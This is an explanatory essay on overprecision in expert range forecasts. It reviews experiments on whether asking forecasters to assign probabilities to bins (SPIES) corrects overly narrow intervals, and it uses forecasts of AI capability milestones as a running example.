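# Overprecision in expert forecasts, and whether dividing the range into bins corrects it for AI capability milestones

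## Overprecision and the four ways of asking for a range

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people for ranges, such as two numbers between which they are 90% sure the length of the Nile lies. Over many such questions, the ranges turn out too narrow and contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. An economist who gives a range for next year's inflation, or an AI researcher who gives a span of years for some technical advance, can make the same mistake with more serious consequences. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) retells the case of a leading US manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

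One proposed remedy for overprecision is to change the question rather than try to change the person answering it. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the full range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability that the answer fell in each one, a method they named SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). To judge whether bins help, we need to know what overprecision is, how the bin question relates to older ways of asking for a range, and what makes one range better than another.

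### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several faults that need not occur together. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the research literature into three. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of an estimate, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose that 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5 out of 10, but 20 of them scored above 5. As a group, the students were too sure of their scores, even though the 20 who were wrong had underestimated theirs.

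Moore and Healy found that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Many of the overestimation studies used a design that cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. For example, the experimenter asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure the person is of her answer. If she is too sure, she has overestimated both her performance on that item and the precision of her knowledge. Asking for a numerical range avoids this problem, because the range's position shows what she believes and its width shows how firmly she believes it.

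Overestimation and overplacement also change direction depending on how hard the task is. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the opposite. Moore and Healy found overprecision more persistent. In the experiments they reviewed, changing the wording of the question altered its degree but did not turn it into underprecision. In *The three faces of overconfidence*, Collins warns against using evidence of one kind of overconfidence to prove another. For example, the fact that 90% of people think they are better than average drivers does not show that a chief executive overrated an acquisition. Likewise, in technology forecasts, a researcher can be far too optimistic about the date of an advance and still give a range wide enough to contain it.

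### Hit rate and calibration

The hit rate is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. A forecaster is calibrated when her hit rate matches her stated confidence, so 90% of her 90% ranges should contain the true value. McKenzie and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, put the typical hit rate of 90% ranges between 30% and 60%. Moore and Healy put it below 50%. Fifteen years later, *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) still described such ranges as containing the true value as little as half the time.

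The shortfall appears at other confidence levels too. In a blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes a 1969 report by Alpert and Raiffa, who collected ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Half the true values should have fallen inside these ranges, but only about 33% did. The 1981 review *Calibration of Probabilities* found that 20% to 50% of true values lay outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of them.

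Gelman estimates how much too narrow these ranges were by assuming a bell-shaped distribution. A range that catches a third of outcomes reaches 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre, and one that catches half reaches 0.67, so Alpert and Raiffa's subjects needed ranges about 1.56 times as wide. By the same arithmetic, a 90% range that catches only half of outcomes reaches 0.67 standard deviations instead of 1.64, so it is about 41% of the right width. In an earlier paper, also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman reported ranges that were sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration required. Alpert and Raiffa begged their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", but they also noted that the error varied a great deal between questions and between individuals, so simply telling people to widen their ranges is an imprecise correction.

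A hit rate is calculated over a set of ranges, and a small set gives little evidence about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% ranges will miss one on average, but will miss three or more about 7% of the time. A single 90% range can only hit or miss, and a calibrated forecaster will miss one time in ten.

Some critics doubt that the laboratory finding reveals much about belief. Collins reports the objection that ordinary people do not express confidence in ranges of this kind, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the error. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, adds that in conversation people reasonably give up some accuracy to be informative. A guest asked when she will arrive for dinner says "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8", though safer, would be of little use to the cook. One reader replied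 that this explains why people use something like 50% ranges in daily life, but gives them no reason to keep doing so when a researcher asks for 90%. The reply seems right about what people ought to do, but they may still hold a sensible belief and report it badly. If so, asking about the same belief in a different way might get a better answer.

### One question in four formats

Researchers have four main ways of asking forecasters for a range. In the example used here, a hypothetical forecaster in late 2026 estimates the year in which an AI system will first score 90% on a stated test. This is a capability milestone, meaning a defined task or test score that AI systems have not reached when someone makes the forecast.

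| Format | What the questioner fixes | The question | The answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct interval | A confidence level | Between which two years, inclusive, are you 90% sure the date will fall? | 2028 and 2039 |
| Fractile | Probabilities | By the end of which year is the chance 5%? 50%? 95%? | 2027, 2030, 2039 |
| Cumulative | Years | What is the chance by the end of 2028? 2030? 2033? | 20%, 50%, 75% |
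| Partitioned | Bins that cover every possibility without overlap | What is the chance of each: by the end of 2027; 2028; 2029–2030; 2031–2033; 2034–2039; later or never? | 5%, 15%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 5% (the sum must be 100%) |

People who survey AI researchers call the fractile format the fixed-probabilities framing and the cumulative format the fixed-years framing.

All the answers in the table come from one belief distribution, the probabilities a person gives to all possible outcomes. F(t) is the probability that some system has reached the score by the end of year t. It starts near zero and can only rise. In the cumulative format, the questioner names t and the forecaster supplies F(t). In the fractile format, the questioner names a probability and the forecaster finds the t at which F reaches it. A bin's probability is the difference between two values of F. For 2031–2033, it is F(2033)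 − F(2030), or 75% − 50% = 25%. The 90% range runs from where F reaches 5% to where it reaches 95%, and the four bins between those points add up to 90%.

The equivalence is not exact. A direct interval question does not specify how the remaining 10% is split between earlier and later dates. On the belief in the table, for example, the span from today to about 2038 also holds roughly 90%. Researchers usually assume an even split of 5% on each side. Bins and cumulative questions show the curve only at the years the questioner picked. If no bin edge falls at 5% or 95%, the analyst has to split a bin and assume how probability is spread within it. A forecaster who thinks it 8% likely that the milestone never arrives cannot name a 95% year, though she can put that 8% in a bin marked "never".

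With those conventions settled, a person with one firm belief distribution would give matching answers in all four formats. So if researchers randomly assign people to different formats and the groups' answers differ systematically, the format caused the difference. This difference alone does not show which format is better, or prove that people already have a complete distribution in mind that some formats measure more accurately than others. They may form an answer only when asked, and do so differently each time.

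Outside the laboratory, the choice of format often depends on practical matters. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes two examples from epidemiology. Teams in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's flu forecasting challenge filled in bins, while the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in 2020, asked for 23 fractiles. To set bins, organisers need to know roughly where the answers will fall, and in a new epidemic the numbers varied so widely between places and weeks that a sensible set of bins might not have been feasible. Forecasts of AI progress can run into the same difficulty, since whoever sets the bins has to decide beforehand how early and how late the plausible dates go.

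### Scoring a range

Hit rate, which the experiments report, is not enough to rank the formats. A very wide range always hits, so a format that only made people give wider ranges would look like a cure for overprecision. Anyone can also reach exactly 90% without knowing anything, by giving absurdly wide ranges to nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one to the tenth.

McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both ranges are right, but only the narrow one helps a buyer decide on a bid. Even if it sells for $525,000, just outside the narrow range, they expect many people would still prefer the narrow estimate.

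The interval score puts a price on this trade. Bracher and colleagues set it out for any confidence level; for a 90% range from l to u, with true value y, it is

score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

The distance is zero when the range contains y, and lower scores are better. In general, the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range, so it is 2/0.1 = 20 for a 90% range and 2/0.2 = 10 for an 80% range. For the house that sells for $525,000, the narrow estimate scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000, and the wide one scores 600,000.

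The number 20 gives a forecaster a reason to report her range honestly. If she raises the upper end by one unit, the extra width adds one point to her penalty for certain, but she avoids 20 points if the truth lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore improves her expected score as long as she gives that outcome a chance above 1 in 20. She should stop where she sees exactly a 5% chance that the truth is higher, and the same reasoning puts the lower end where she sees a 5% chance that it is lower. Statisticians call a score proper when a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting what she believes.

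Haran and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up forecaster who predicts the high temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead. Her direct 90% range is 25–40°F, and the range derived from her bins is 15–54°F. Lower scores are better. If the high is 45°F, the narrow range has a width of 15 and misses by 5, so it scores 15 + 20 × 5 = 115. The wide range contains 45, so it scores only its width, 39. If the high is 32°F, both ranges contain it, and the narrow range scores better, with 15 against 39.

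Every day, the wide range's extra 24 degrees of width add the same penalty as a miss of 1.2 degrees. The narrow range therefore scores better whenever the temperature lands between 23.8 and 41.2°F, which extends slightly past both its ends. Over many such days, the wide range scores better only if the narrow one misses often enough and by enough. Their average scores would be equal if the narrow range missed by 12 degrees on the warm side one day in ten and hit on the other nine.

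In real forecasts, too, a model whose hit rate is closer to its stated confidence can get a worse score. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts from the 2016–2017 flu season. SARIMA's 80% ranges contained 88% of the observed values and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA was better calibrated. The two models' ranges were about equally wide, but SARIMA received larger penalties for its misses. On a weighted version of the interval score, which combines ranges at eleven confidence levels with the error of the median, KCDE averaged 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35, where lower is better.

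## The 2010 experiments that proposed bins as a remedy

Haran and colleagues begin their paper with an online calculator that Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, offered to people deciding whether to rent or buy a home. Users entered the percentage they expected the home to gain in value each year, and the calculator rejected any number below zero. US house prices fell from 2007 onwards, at one point by 12% in a year, but the calculator kept rejecting negative numbers until December 2010. Haran and colleagues treat this as a case of overprecision, in which Freddie Mac failed to consider part of the range of possible outcomes. Their remedy is to show the forecaster the whole range. However, the question writer still decides what that range is, and bins from 0% to 100% would also have left out falling prices.

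### Why they expected bins to help

The main argument for bins in the 2010 experiments was that they make people consider extreme values. Someone who gives a direct interval for next month's temperature thinks of the likely values and builds a range around them, and she may never consider 30°F. If 30–39°F is one of the bins, she has to give it a probability, even if it is zero. In his 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran adds that people are less overconfident when they start from all the possible answers and eliminate the least likely than when they pick out the likely ones.

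Bins also require several judgments instead of one, so a person answering a question with nine bins gives nine numbers. Soll and Klayman had modestly reduced overprecision in 2004 by asking people for the two ends of a range separately.

With bins, forecasters assign probabilities to given ranges, and people seem to be better at this than at producing a range for a given probability. In earlier experiments, one group wrote down ranges that they were supposedly 90% sure of, and a second group estimated how likely those ranges were to contain the truth. The second group's estimates were below 90%. People also tend to overstate the probabilities of outcomes when they judge them one at a time. If the bins have to total 100%, a forecaster can raise one only by lowering another.

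Winman, Hansson and Juslin had already designed a method based on the difference between judging ranges and producing them. They showed people a range, asked for its probability, and then widened or narrowed it until the answer matched the target probability. The resulting ranges were less overprecise than those people produced directly, but the overprecision returned when people went back to producing ranges themselves. Haran and colleagues hoped that bins would also change how people thought when they later answered in another format, an effect known as carryover.

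SPIES combines all these features, and none of the three experiments removes them one at a time. For example, no group filled in bins without having to reach a total of 100%. The experiments can therefore show whether SPIES works, but they provide much less evidence about why it works.

### How bins become a 90% range

To compare SPIES with direct intervals, Haran and colleagues had to turn each person's bins into a 90% range. They started with the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins as long as the total stayed at or below 90%. They then added the fraction of the next most probable neighbour needed to bring the total to exactly 90%.

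Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for a temperature:

| 40–50°F | 50–60°F | 60–70°F | 70–80°F | 80–90°F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The calculation starts with the 60–70°F bin, at 40%. Adding 70–80°F brings the total to 65%, and adding 50–60°F brings it to 85%. The next most probable neighbour, 80–90°F, holds 10%, but only 5% is needed to reach 90%, so the range includes half of that bin and stops at 85°F. The forecaster's 90% range is therefore 50–85°F.

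The same answers also yield a range at any other confidence level. For a 70% range, the bins from 60 to 80°F again supply 65%, and a quarter of the 50–60°F bin supplies the other 5%, which gives 57.5–80°F. Someone who had only stated a 90% interval directly would have to answer a new question to give a 70% range.

The calculation assumes that probability is spread evenly within each bin. It also tends to give narrow ranges, because it gathers the most probable bins without leaving 5% on each side. The two approaches agree in the example, but if the probabilities were 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the four bins from 50 to 90°F, the SPIES range would be about 50–77°F, while the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would be 51–80°F. Haran and colleagues call their calculation conservative because it tends to give narrower ranges. They did not want SPIES to score more hits merely because the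 conversion produced wide ranges.

Bins with only one edge, such as "below 40°F", need another assumption, because half of an unlimited bin has no definite width. In their first experiment, Haran and colleagues treated such bins as 10 degrees wide. That is reasonable for temperatures, but a bin labelled "later or never" in a forecast of an AI milestone has no obvious defensible width.

### Bins, fractiles and direct intervals in Pittsburgh

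In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person answered in three formats, in random order: a direct 90% interval, the 5th and 95th fractiles, and nine bins. Seven bins were 10 degrees wide and covered 40–109°F, and the other two covered all temperatures below and above that range.

The actual highs fell between 67 and 73°F. The SPIES ranges contained the actual high 88% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 90%. The direct intervals and the fractile ranges each contained it 74% of the time. The tie was a coincidence, since 26 people gave a range that contained the actual high in only one of those two formats.

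SPIES ranges averaged 31.8 degrees in width and direct intervals 23.6, so much of SPIES's advantage could come from the extra width. We can check whether the extra width was worthwhile with the interval score, which is a 90% range's width plus 20 points for each degree by which it misses. Lower scores are better. The wider ranges added 8.2 points per forecast, but SPIES had 15 more hits among the 103 people. If all the other misses stayed the same size, SPIES scored better overall provided those 15 direct intervals had missed by more than about 2.8 degrees on average. That seems plausible, but Haran and colleagues reported hit rates and not the sizes of the misses.

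Extra width cannot explain SPIES's advantage over fractiles, because the fractile ranges were slightly wider on average, at 33.2 degrees. They also varied far more from person to person. Eight of them went below 30°F or above 119°F, which no SPIES range could do once the open-ended bins were treated as 10 degrees wide. A few very wide ranges raise the average width without adding many hits, so a typical fractile range was probably narrower than the average suggests. SPIES may have done better here partly because the bins kept people's ranges more alike.

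Haran and colleagues conclude that making several judgments is probably not the main reason bins work, since fractiles also require more than one. This inference is weak because fractiles require only two judgments, compared with nine for bins.

Haran and colleagues also did not record the order in which each person used the three formats. If filling in bins makes people widen their later direct intervals, some of the direct intervals in this experiment were widened in this way, and the true gap between the formats is larger than 14 points.

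### Changing the bins in Washington

The second experiment tested whether the range and number of bins matter. Haran and colleagues paid 116 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five cents each to forecast the high temperature in Washington, DC, one month ahead. One group gave direct 90% intervals. The other four each received a different set of either ten or twenty bins, covering either 100 degrees (from the lowest to the highest February temperature on record) or 200 degrees. Every set also had an open bin at each end.

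The actual highs fell between 31 and 40°F. Overall, SPIES had a hit rate of 74%, against 29% for direct intervals. Each of the four sets of bins beat the direct intervals, but their results were far from identical, as the figures in Haran's dissertation show:

| Span of the bins | Number of bins, without the open ends | Width of each bin | Hit rate | Average width of the 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
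| 100°F | 20 | 5°F | 62% | 25.5°F |
| 100°F | 10 | 10°F | 81% | 33.4°F |
| 200°F | 20 | 10°F | 69% | 33.5°F |
| 200°F | 10 | 20°F | 83% | 45.0°F |

Finer bins gave narrower ranges. The two groups with 10-degree bins produced ranges of almost the same width, although one group's bins covered twice the span of the other's, so the size of the bins seems to have mattered more than their total span. The hit rate was also lower with twenty bins than with ten. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the groups contained only 21 to 26 people each, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

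Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Haran and colleagues published MATLAB code that converts bins into ranges on the assumption that probability is spread evenly within each bin. Under that assumption, even a forecaster who puts 100% on one bin gets a 90% range that covers 90% of the bin's width. The narrowest possible 90% range is therefore 4.5 degrees with 5-degree bins and 18 degrees with 20-degree bins.

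The effect is larger when a belief straddles the edge between two bins. A forecaster might be sure that the high will be between 30 and 39°F and think each degree equally likely. Her direct 90% interval would be 9 degrees wide. In the coarsest set, one bin ended at 34°F and the next began at 35°F, so she would give each 50%. Her SPIES range would consist of one whole bin and four-fifths of the other, or 36 degrees. The same belief would give 18 degrees with 10-degree bins and 9 degrees with 5-degree bins. The actual temperatures were around this edge, so her 36-degree range would have been certain to contain them.

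This arithmetic does not explain the whole result. With 5-degree bins, where it adds little width, the hit rate was still more than twice that of direct intervals. The number of bins also affected people's answers. On average, people shown ten bins assigned a probability above zero to 4.2 of them, while people shown twenty did so for 6.4. The second group would have needed roughly twice as many bins as the first to cover the same spread of temperatures. This is an example of partition dependence, in which judged probabilities change with how the range is divided into bins.

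All these hit rates need to be read with caution. Direct intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time in Pittsburgh and 29% in Washington, though the question was nearly the same. The participants came from different pools, but asking everyone about one temperature is also a problem, because if the weather is unusual for the month, people who share the same reasonable expectation all miss together. A hundred people answering one question provide much less information about calibration than a hundred separate questions would.

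### Election years and the full range of answers

The third experiment dealt with this problem by using 16 questions. In a laboratory, 334 Pittsburgh residents estimated the year each 20th-century US president first won election. They gave direct 90% intervals for eight presidents and used ten bins, one for each decade, for the other eight. Half the participants began with the bins and half with the direct intervals.

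The quiz also tested another explanation for the earlier results. In the temperature experiments, the bins may have hinted at which answers were reasonable, and people giving direct intervals did not receive that hint. In the quiz, everyone knew that the answer lay between 1900 and 1999, and the computer rejected direct intervals that went outside those years. Some of the true answers also lay near the ends of the range, whereas the temperatures had fallen near the middle.

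SPIES still did better, with a hit rate of 77% against 54%, though that was well short of 90%. Its ranges were also twice as wide, at 36.3 years against 18.2. By the same arithmetic as before, the extra width would improve the interval score if the misses it prevented had averaged more than about four years, and guesses about Taft or Harding could easily be off by that much.

Some of the extra width came from the decade-long bins, not from doubt. A participant who knew that Kennedy won in 1960 could give a direct interval of a single year. With SPIES, she had no way to report the exact year, and if she put 100% on the 1960s, her range would be at least nine years wide.

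Bins made people's ranges wider, but in all three experiments the midpoints of the SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth than those of the direct intervals. We would expect this of a remedy for overprecision, but it means that bins will help a forecaster whose central estimate is badly wrong only if they widen her range enough to include the truth.

As Haran and colleagues had hoped, people who had already used bins gave wider direct intervals, averaging 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 years among people who gave direct intervals first. Practice alone did not seem to be responsible, because people's direct intervals did not widen over eight questions. The intervals given after using bins were still much narrower than SPIES ranges, and Haran and colleagues did not show that the added width made them contain the correct answer more often.

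### When bins changed later answers

Haran investigated carryover in three more experiments for his dissertation, using a task that let him check the calibration of a single answer. Participants saw 100 numbers on a screen for two seconds. They then either gave a range that should contain 90% of those numbers or estimated the percentage in each of ten bins. If someone's 90% range contained only 64 of the 100 numbers, it was too narrow.

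Haran first tested whether the carryover from bins to direct ranges depends on remembering useful facts. Someone who has just thought about every decade of the 20th century might find it easier to put a date to the next president they are asked about, without having learned anything general about uncertainty. In the experiment, 155 participants used both formats, either on one set of numbers or on two sets with no numbers in common. When people gave direct ranges first, the ranges contained about 64% of the numbers. When they used bins first, their direct ranges contained 76% if the set was the same and 79% if it was different. Since carryover appeared even when nothing from the first set could help with the second, Haran concluded that bins had changed how people turned their knowledge into a range.

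Another experiment, with 142 participants, compared two explanations of that change. People might learn the habit of scanning the whole range, or they might begin to doubt themselves when the bins include values they do not remember seeing. Everyone practised on one set of numbers, using either bins or a direct range, and then gave a direct range for a new set. The practice numbers clustered in the middle for some participants and were spread almost evenly for others.

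| Practice numbers | Share of the new set in the direct range, after practice with bins | After practice with a direct range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustered in the middle | 78% | 57% |
| Spread almost evenly | 64% | 67% |

Bins helped only when most of the practice numbers were in the middle and many of the bins were nearly empty. Haran took this as evidence that doubt explained the benefit. If people had instead learned to scan the range, evenly spread numbers should have helped at least as much.

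Haran's last experiment varied how much people knew before they filled in the bins. The 136 participants saw the clustered practice numbers for half a second, two seconds or eight seconds. Haran expected bins to cause doubt only in the two-second group, because people who saw the numbers for half a second had little knowledge to question, and people who saw them for eight seconds had good reason to trust what they remembered. The ranges participants later gave directly contained 65% of the new numbers in the half-second group, 78% in the two-second group and 66% in the eight-second group, as he had predicted.

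The explanation has weaknesses. Haran acknowledges that he neither measured doubt nor manipulated it directly, and that a simpler way of making people doubt themselves might work as well. His results are also hard to reconcile. In the experiment with 155 participants, carryover appeared after practice on numbers with a standard deviation of about 22. In the later experiment, the evenly spread numbers, which produced no carryover, had a standard deviation of about 26, and the clustered numbers had one of about 11. The set that produced carryover in the earlier experiment was therefore much closer in spread to the later set that did not than to the clustered set. Several key comparisons were only modestly significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04.

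The practice answers in the last experiment also show that bins can overcorrect. Among people who saw the clustered numbers for two seconds, the 90% SPIES ranges contained 99% of the numbers and were 84 numbers wide on average. A range about 36 wide, placed in the middle, would have been enough to contain 90%. These people had become underprecise, but their hit rate alone would have made their answers look excellent.

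### Using bins to order stock

Decisions can reveal too much doubt as well as too little, because both lead to mistakes. Ren and Croson, in *Overconfidence in newsvendor orders* (2013), studied a standard problem in which a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Ordering too much leaves unsold stock that is wasted, and ordering too little loses sales.

Suppose a newspaper seller buys copies for $3 and sells them for $12. Another copy is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25%, so she should order enough that she sees a 75% chance of demand being no higher. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the best order is about 120 copies. If she is overprecise and thinks the standard deviation is 15, she will order only 110. If each copy costs her $9 instead, the best order is about 80, but she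 will order 90. Overprecision moves her orders towards the mean in both cases, so she orders too little when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. *The overconfident newsvendor* (2017) derives the same pattern mathematically.

In their first experiment, Ren and Croson measured how precise each participant's beliefs were. More overprecise people placed more biased orders, and overprecision explained almost a third of the ordering mistakes. This was a correlation, so some other trait could have caused both. In the second experiment, participants randomly assigned to use SPIES were less overprecise and placed less biased orders than a control group.

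The result is useful because a seller who overestimates the spread of demand also orders badly, choosing quantities too far from the mean. If bins had only made people exaggerate their doubt, and they had acted on it, their orders could have become worse. But in the newsvendor problem the experimenter sets the distribution of demand, so the correct amount of doubt is known, whereas someone forecasting a single event has no such distribution to check her answer against.

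## Later experiments that tested the remedy

The wider ranges in the 2010 experiments could mean that bins make people less certain, or that equally certain people give wider ranges when they use bins than when they answer direct questions. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, tried to separate these explanations by asking everyone the same questions about confidence, whichever format they had used. In most of their ten experiments, people who had filled in bins became slightly more confident, although Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm that bins reduce overconfidence.

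### Why wider ranges may not mean more doubt

Hu and Simmons object that the 2010 experiments simultaneously changed the task people did and the way the researchers measured their certainty. Someone who sees ten sliders may feel she is supposed to use most of them, and so give a few percent to outcomes she thinks are impossible. Hu and Simmons call this pressure "task demand".

A little of this would be enough to widen a range. Suppose a forecaster estimates the percentage of people who prefer pizza to pasta, using ten bins that are each ten points wide. She is certain that the answer lies between 51% and 80%, and she believes the probabilities of the three bins in that span are 25%, 50% and 25%. Her 90% range would be 26 points wide. Now suppose she gives 2% to each of the other seven bins just because they are there, and scales down the original three to make room. Those three now total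 86%, so the 90% range has to include another whole bin on each side. It becomes 50 points wide, although her belief is the same.

Hu and Simmons also doubt that ranges are a good measure of confidence. In one of their experiments, people could bet on their guesses, and those who rated themselves as more confident were more willing to bet (a correlation of 0.28). The width of people's direct 90% intervals was almost unrelated to their betting (−0.05), and the width of the ranges calculated from bins was only weakly related to it (−0.11). However, the confidence questions had an advantage in this comparison, because they asked about exactly the event that people were betting on.

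### Ten experiments with the same confidence questions

Hu and Simmons recruited Americans online and asked them to guess things that nobody could look up. Some people predicted the results of upcoming football or basketball games. Others estimated what percentage of the survey's respondents would prefer, for example, Thanksgiving to Christmas. Hu and Simmons then randomly assigned each person to fill in bins, give a direct 90% interval or, in the control group, do neither. Finally, everyone rated their confidence in their guess from 1 to 9 and estimated the probability that it was right. A guess usually counted as right if it was within five points of the true figure. Hu and Simmons preregistered all ten experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

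Participants were overconfident in every group of every study. In Study 2, they thought on average that their guesses had a 61% chance of being within five points, but only 38% were. Anything that raised confidence without improving accuracy therefore made the overconfidence worse.

The table shows how much higher confidence was among people who had filled in bins than in the control group. Study 1 had no control group, so its comparison is with people who gave direct intervals.

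| Study | Subject of the guess | People | Confidence rating (1 to 9) | Estimated chance of being right (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Football winners | 511 | +0.13 | −0.9 |
| 2 | Football scores | 583 | +0.58* | +4.3* |
| 3, guess before bins | Preferences | 1,816 in total | +0.34* | +4.2* |
| 3, guess after bins | Preferences | | +0.23* | +4.6* |
| 4 | Preferences | 1,213 | +0.04 | −1.0 |
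| 5 | Preferences | 1,277 | +0.33* | +4.0* |
| 6 | Football scores | 1,186 | +0.54* | +1.7 |
| 7 | Preferences | 1,242 | +0.25 | +2.8 |
| 8 | Preferences | 1,275 | +0.26* | +2.3 |
| 9 | Basketball scores | 1,105 | +0.44* | +5.4* |
| 10 | Basketball scores | 946 | +0.48* | +5.2* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

Bins did not significantly lower confidence in any of these studies. The increases in confidence were small, but they appeared for most individual questions as well as in the averages. The evidence from betting is weaker. In Study 2, people received 20 cents, which they could keep or bet on their guess. If the guess was within five points, their money doubled. The bet made sense only for someone with a better than 50% chance of winning. People who had filled in bins were about 7 percentage points more likely to bet than the control group, but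 the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

Several studies tested conditions under which bins might have worked better. In Study 3, some people filled in the bins before guessing, because people who guess first might arrange their bins to justify the guess. Their confidence rose about as much as that of people who guessed first, and their guesses were no more accurate. In Study 4, half the participants had to say exactly how many of ten people had a certain preference. Hu and Simmons thought that spreading probability over bins might remind them how hard it is to be exactly right, but bins had no significant effect. In Study 5, some answers were obvious (95% of people preferred chocolate ice cream to cheese ice cream) and others were not (52% preferred chocolate to vanilla). Bins raised confidence equally for both.

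Three experiments in the paper's supplement make the increase look less dependable. In one, 974 people predicted which of two options most respondents would choose, and those who used bins rated their confidence 0.22 points lower than the control group. Hu and Simmons left this experiment out of the main paper because they thought the questions were confusing, and several participants had complained about the instructions. In the other two, they asked 186 and 369 people about their confidence both before and after filling in the bins. More than 60% gave the same answer both times, and the averages did not change significantly. Repeating the question may have encouraged people to repeat their answers, so these two experiments could have missed a small effect.

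Some of the people who did change their answers explained why. Many of those who became more confident said the bins had shown them their guess was in the right region, while many who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they had overlooked. One wrote, "Once I realized how big the scale was, I wasn't as confident anymore." Haran and colleagues had hoped for this drop in confidence, but it was no more common than a rise.

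The increase in confidence also tended to shrink as people answered more questions. In Study 8, bins raised the confidence rating by 0.29 standard deviations on the first prediction and not at all on the fourth. Hu and Simmons do not know whether people got used to the bins or paid less attention towards the end. If people got used to the bins, a professional who fills them in every month might not become more confident.

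### How bins could strengthen a guess

Hu and Simmons next looked for something that would lower confidence. In Studies 6 and 7, they asked some people for their second and third best guesses, expecting this to bring other outcomes to mind, but it made people more confident in their best guess. In Study 8, some people saw the usual ten bins and rated how surprised they would be by an answer in each, which had no significant effect on their confidence. Others ticked every bin that might contain the answer. Ticking lowered the confidence rating by 0.23 points (barely significant, p = 0.047), while giving probabilities to the same bins raised it by 0.26.

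So the increase seemed to come from assigning probabilities, not from looking at the whole range. Studies 9 and 10 tested this with basketball scores. People who only ticked the possible bins were about as confident as the control group. People who assigned probabilities were more confident, whether or not they had ticked the possible bins first. In Study 10, though, the increase in the confidence rating among those who had ticked bins first fell just short of significance (p = 0.065).

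Hu and Simmons conclude that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. One participant in Study 8 guessed 25% and then put most of the probability between 21% and 40%. Someone who does this sees tall bars around their guess and short bars everywhere else, and may take this as confirmation. In most of the studies, people who gave more probability to the bin containing their guess were also more confident in that guess. This correlation is weak support for the explanation, because people who were already confident would fill in the bins that way too. The comparison with ticking is stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to the tasks.

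The unlikely bins themselves may also be part of the explanation. Hu and Simmons cite earlier experiments by Windschitl and Chambers, in which people thought the leading answer more likely when it appeared beside implausible alternatives. But Windschitl and Chambers did not find this effect when people gave numerical probabilities, whereas Hu and Simmons found significant increases in numerical probabilities in five of their studies.

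### Probability on bins that people had ruled out

The group that both ticked bins and assigned probabilities also provides some evidence about task demand. In this group, 62% of participants in Study 9 and 65% in Study 10 gave probability to at least one bin that they had not ticked as possible on the previous page. They had already looked at every bin, so they could not have been noticing these outcomes for the first time.

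This fits the idea that people put probability on bins because the task seems to require it, but there are other possible reasons. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 1% chance may not bother to tick its bin, but may give it 1% when she has a slider for it. Her probabilities would then reflect her belief more accurately than her ticks. The percentages also do not measure how much probability people gave to the bins they left unticked. And since people's direct intervals miss the truth so often, some outcomes they regard as impossible do happen. To find out whether the extra probability was worthwhile, we would need to know how often the result fell in an unticked bin, which Hu and Simmons do not report.

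Hu and Simmons again found that bins usually produce wider ranges. The difference was largest in Study 1, where the 90% ranges for the winning margin averaged 39 points with bins and 19 points when people stated them directly. Bins also gave wider ranges in Studies 3 and 7 and in the supplementary experiment with 974 people. The widths were about the same in Study 2, and in Study 6 the ranges from bins were about 3 points narrower. Hu and Simmons suggest that these exceptions occurred because they had to set limits on the open-ended bins, which restricted the ranges calculated from them. But they had trimmed the directly stated ranges to the same limits, so this may not be the whole explanation.

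In several studies, the same bins widened people's ranges and raised their confidence in their guesses. Both can happen if people put most of the probability close to their guess, which makes them feel that they were right, and spread a little over the distant bins, which widens the range.

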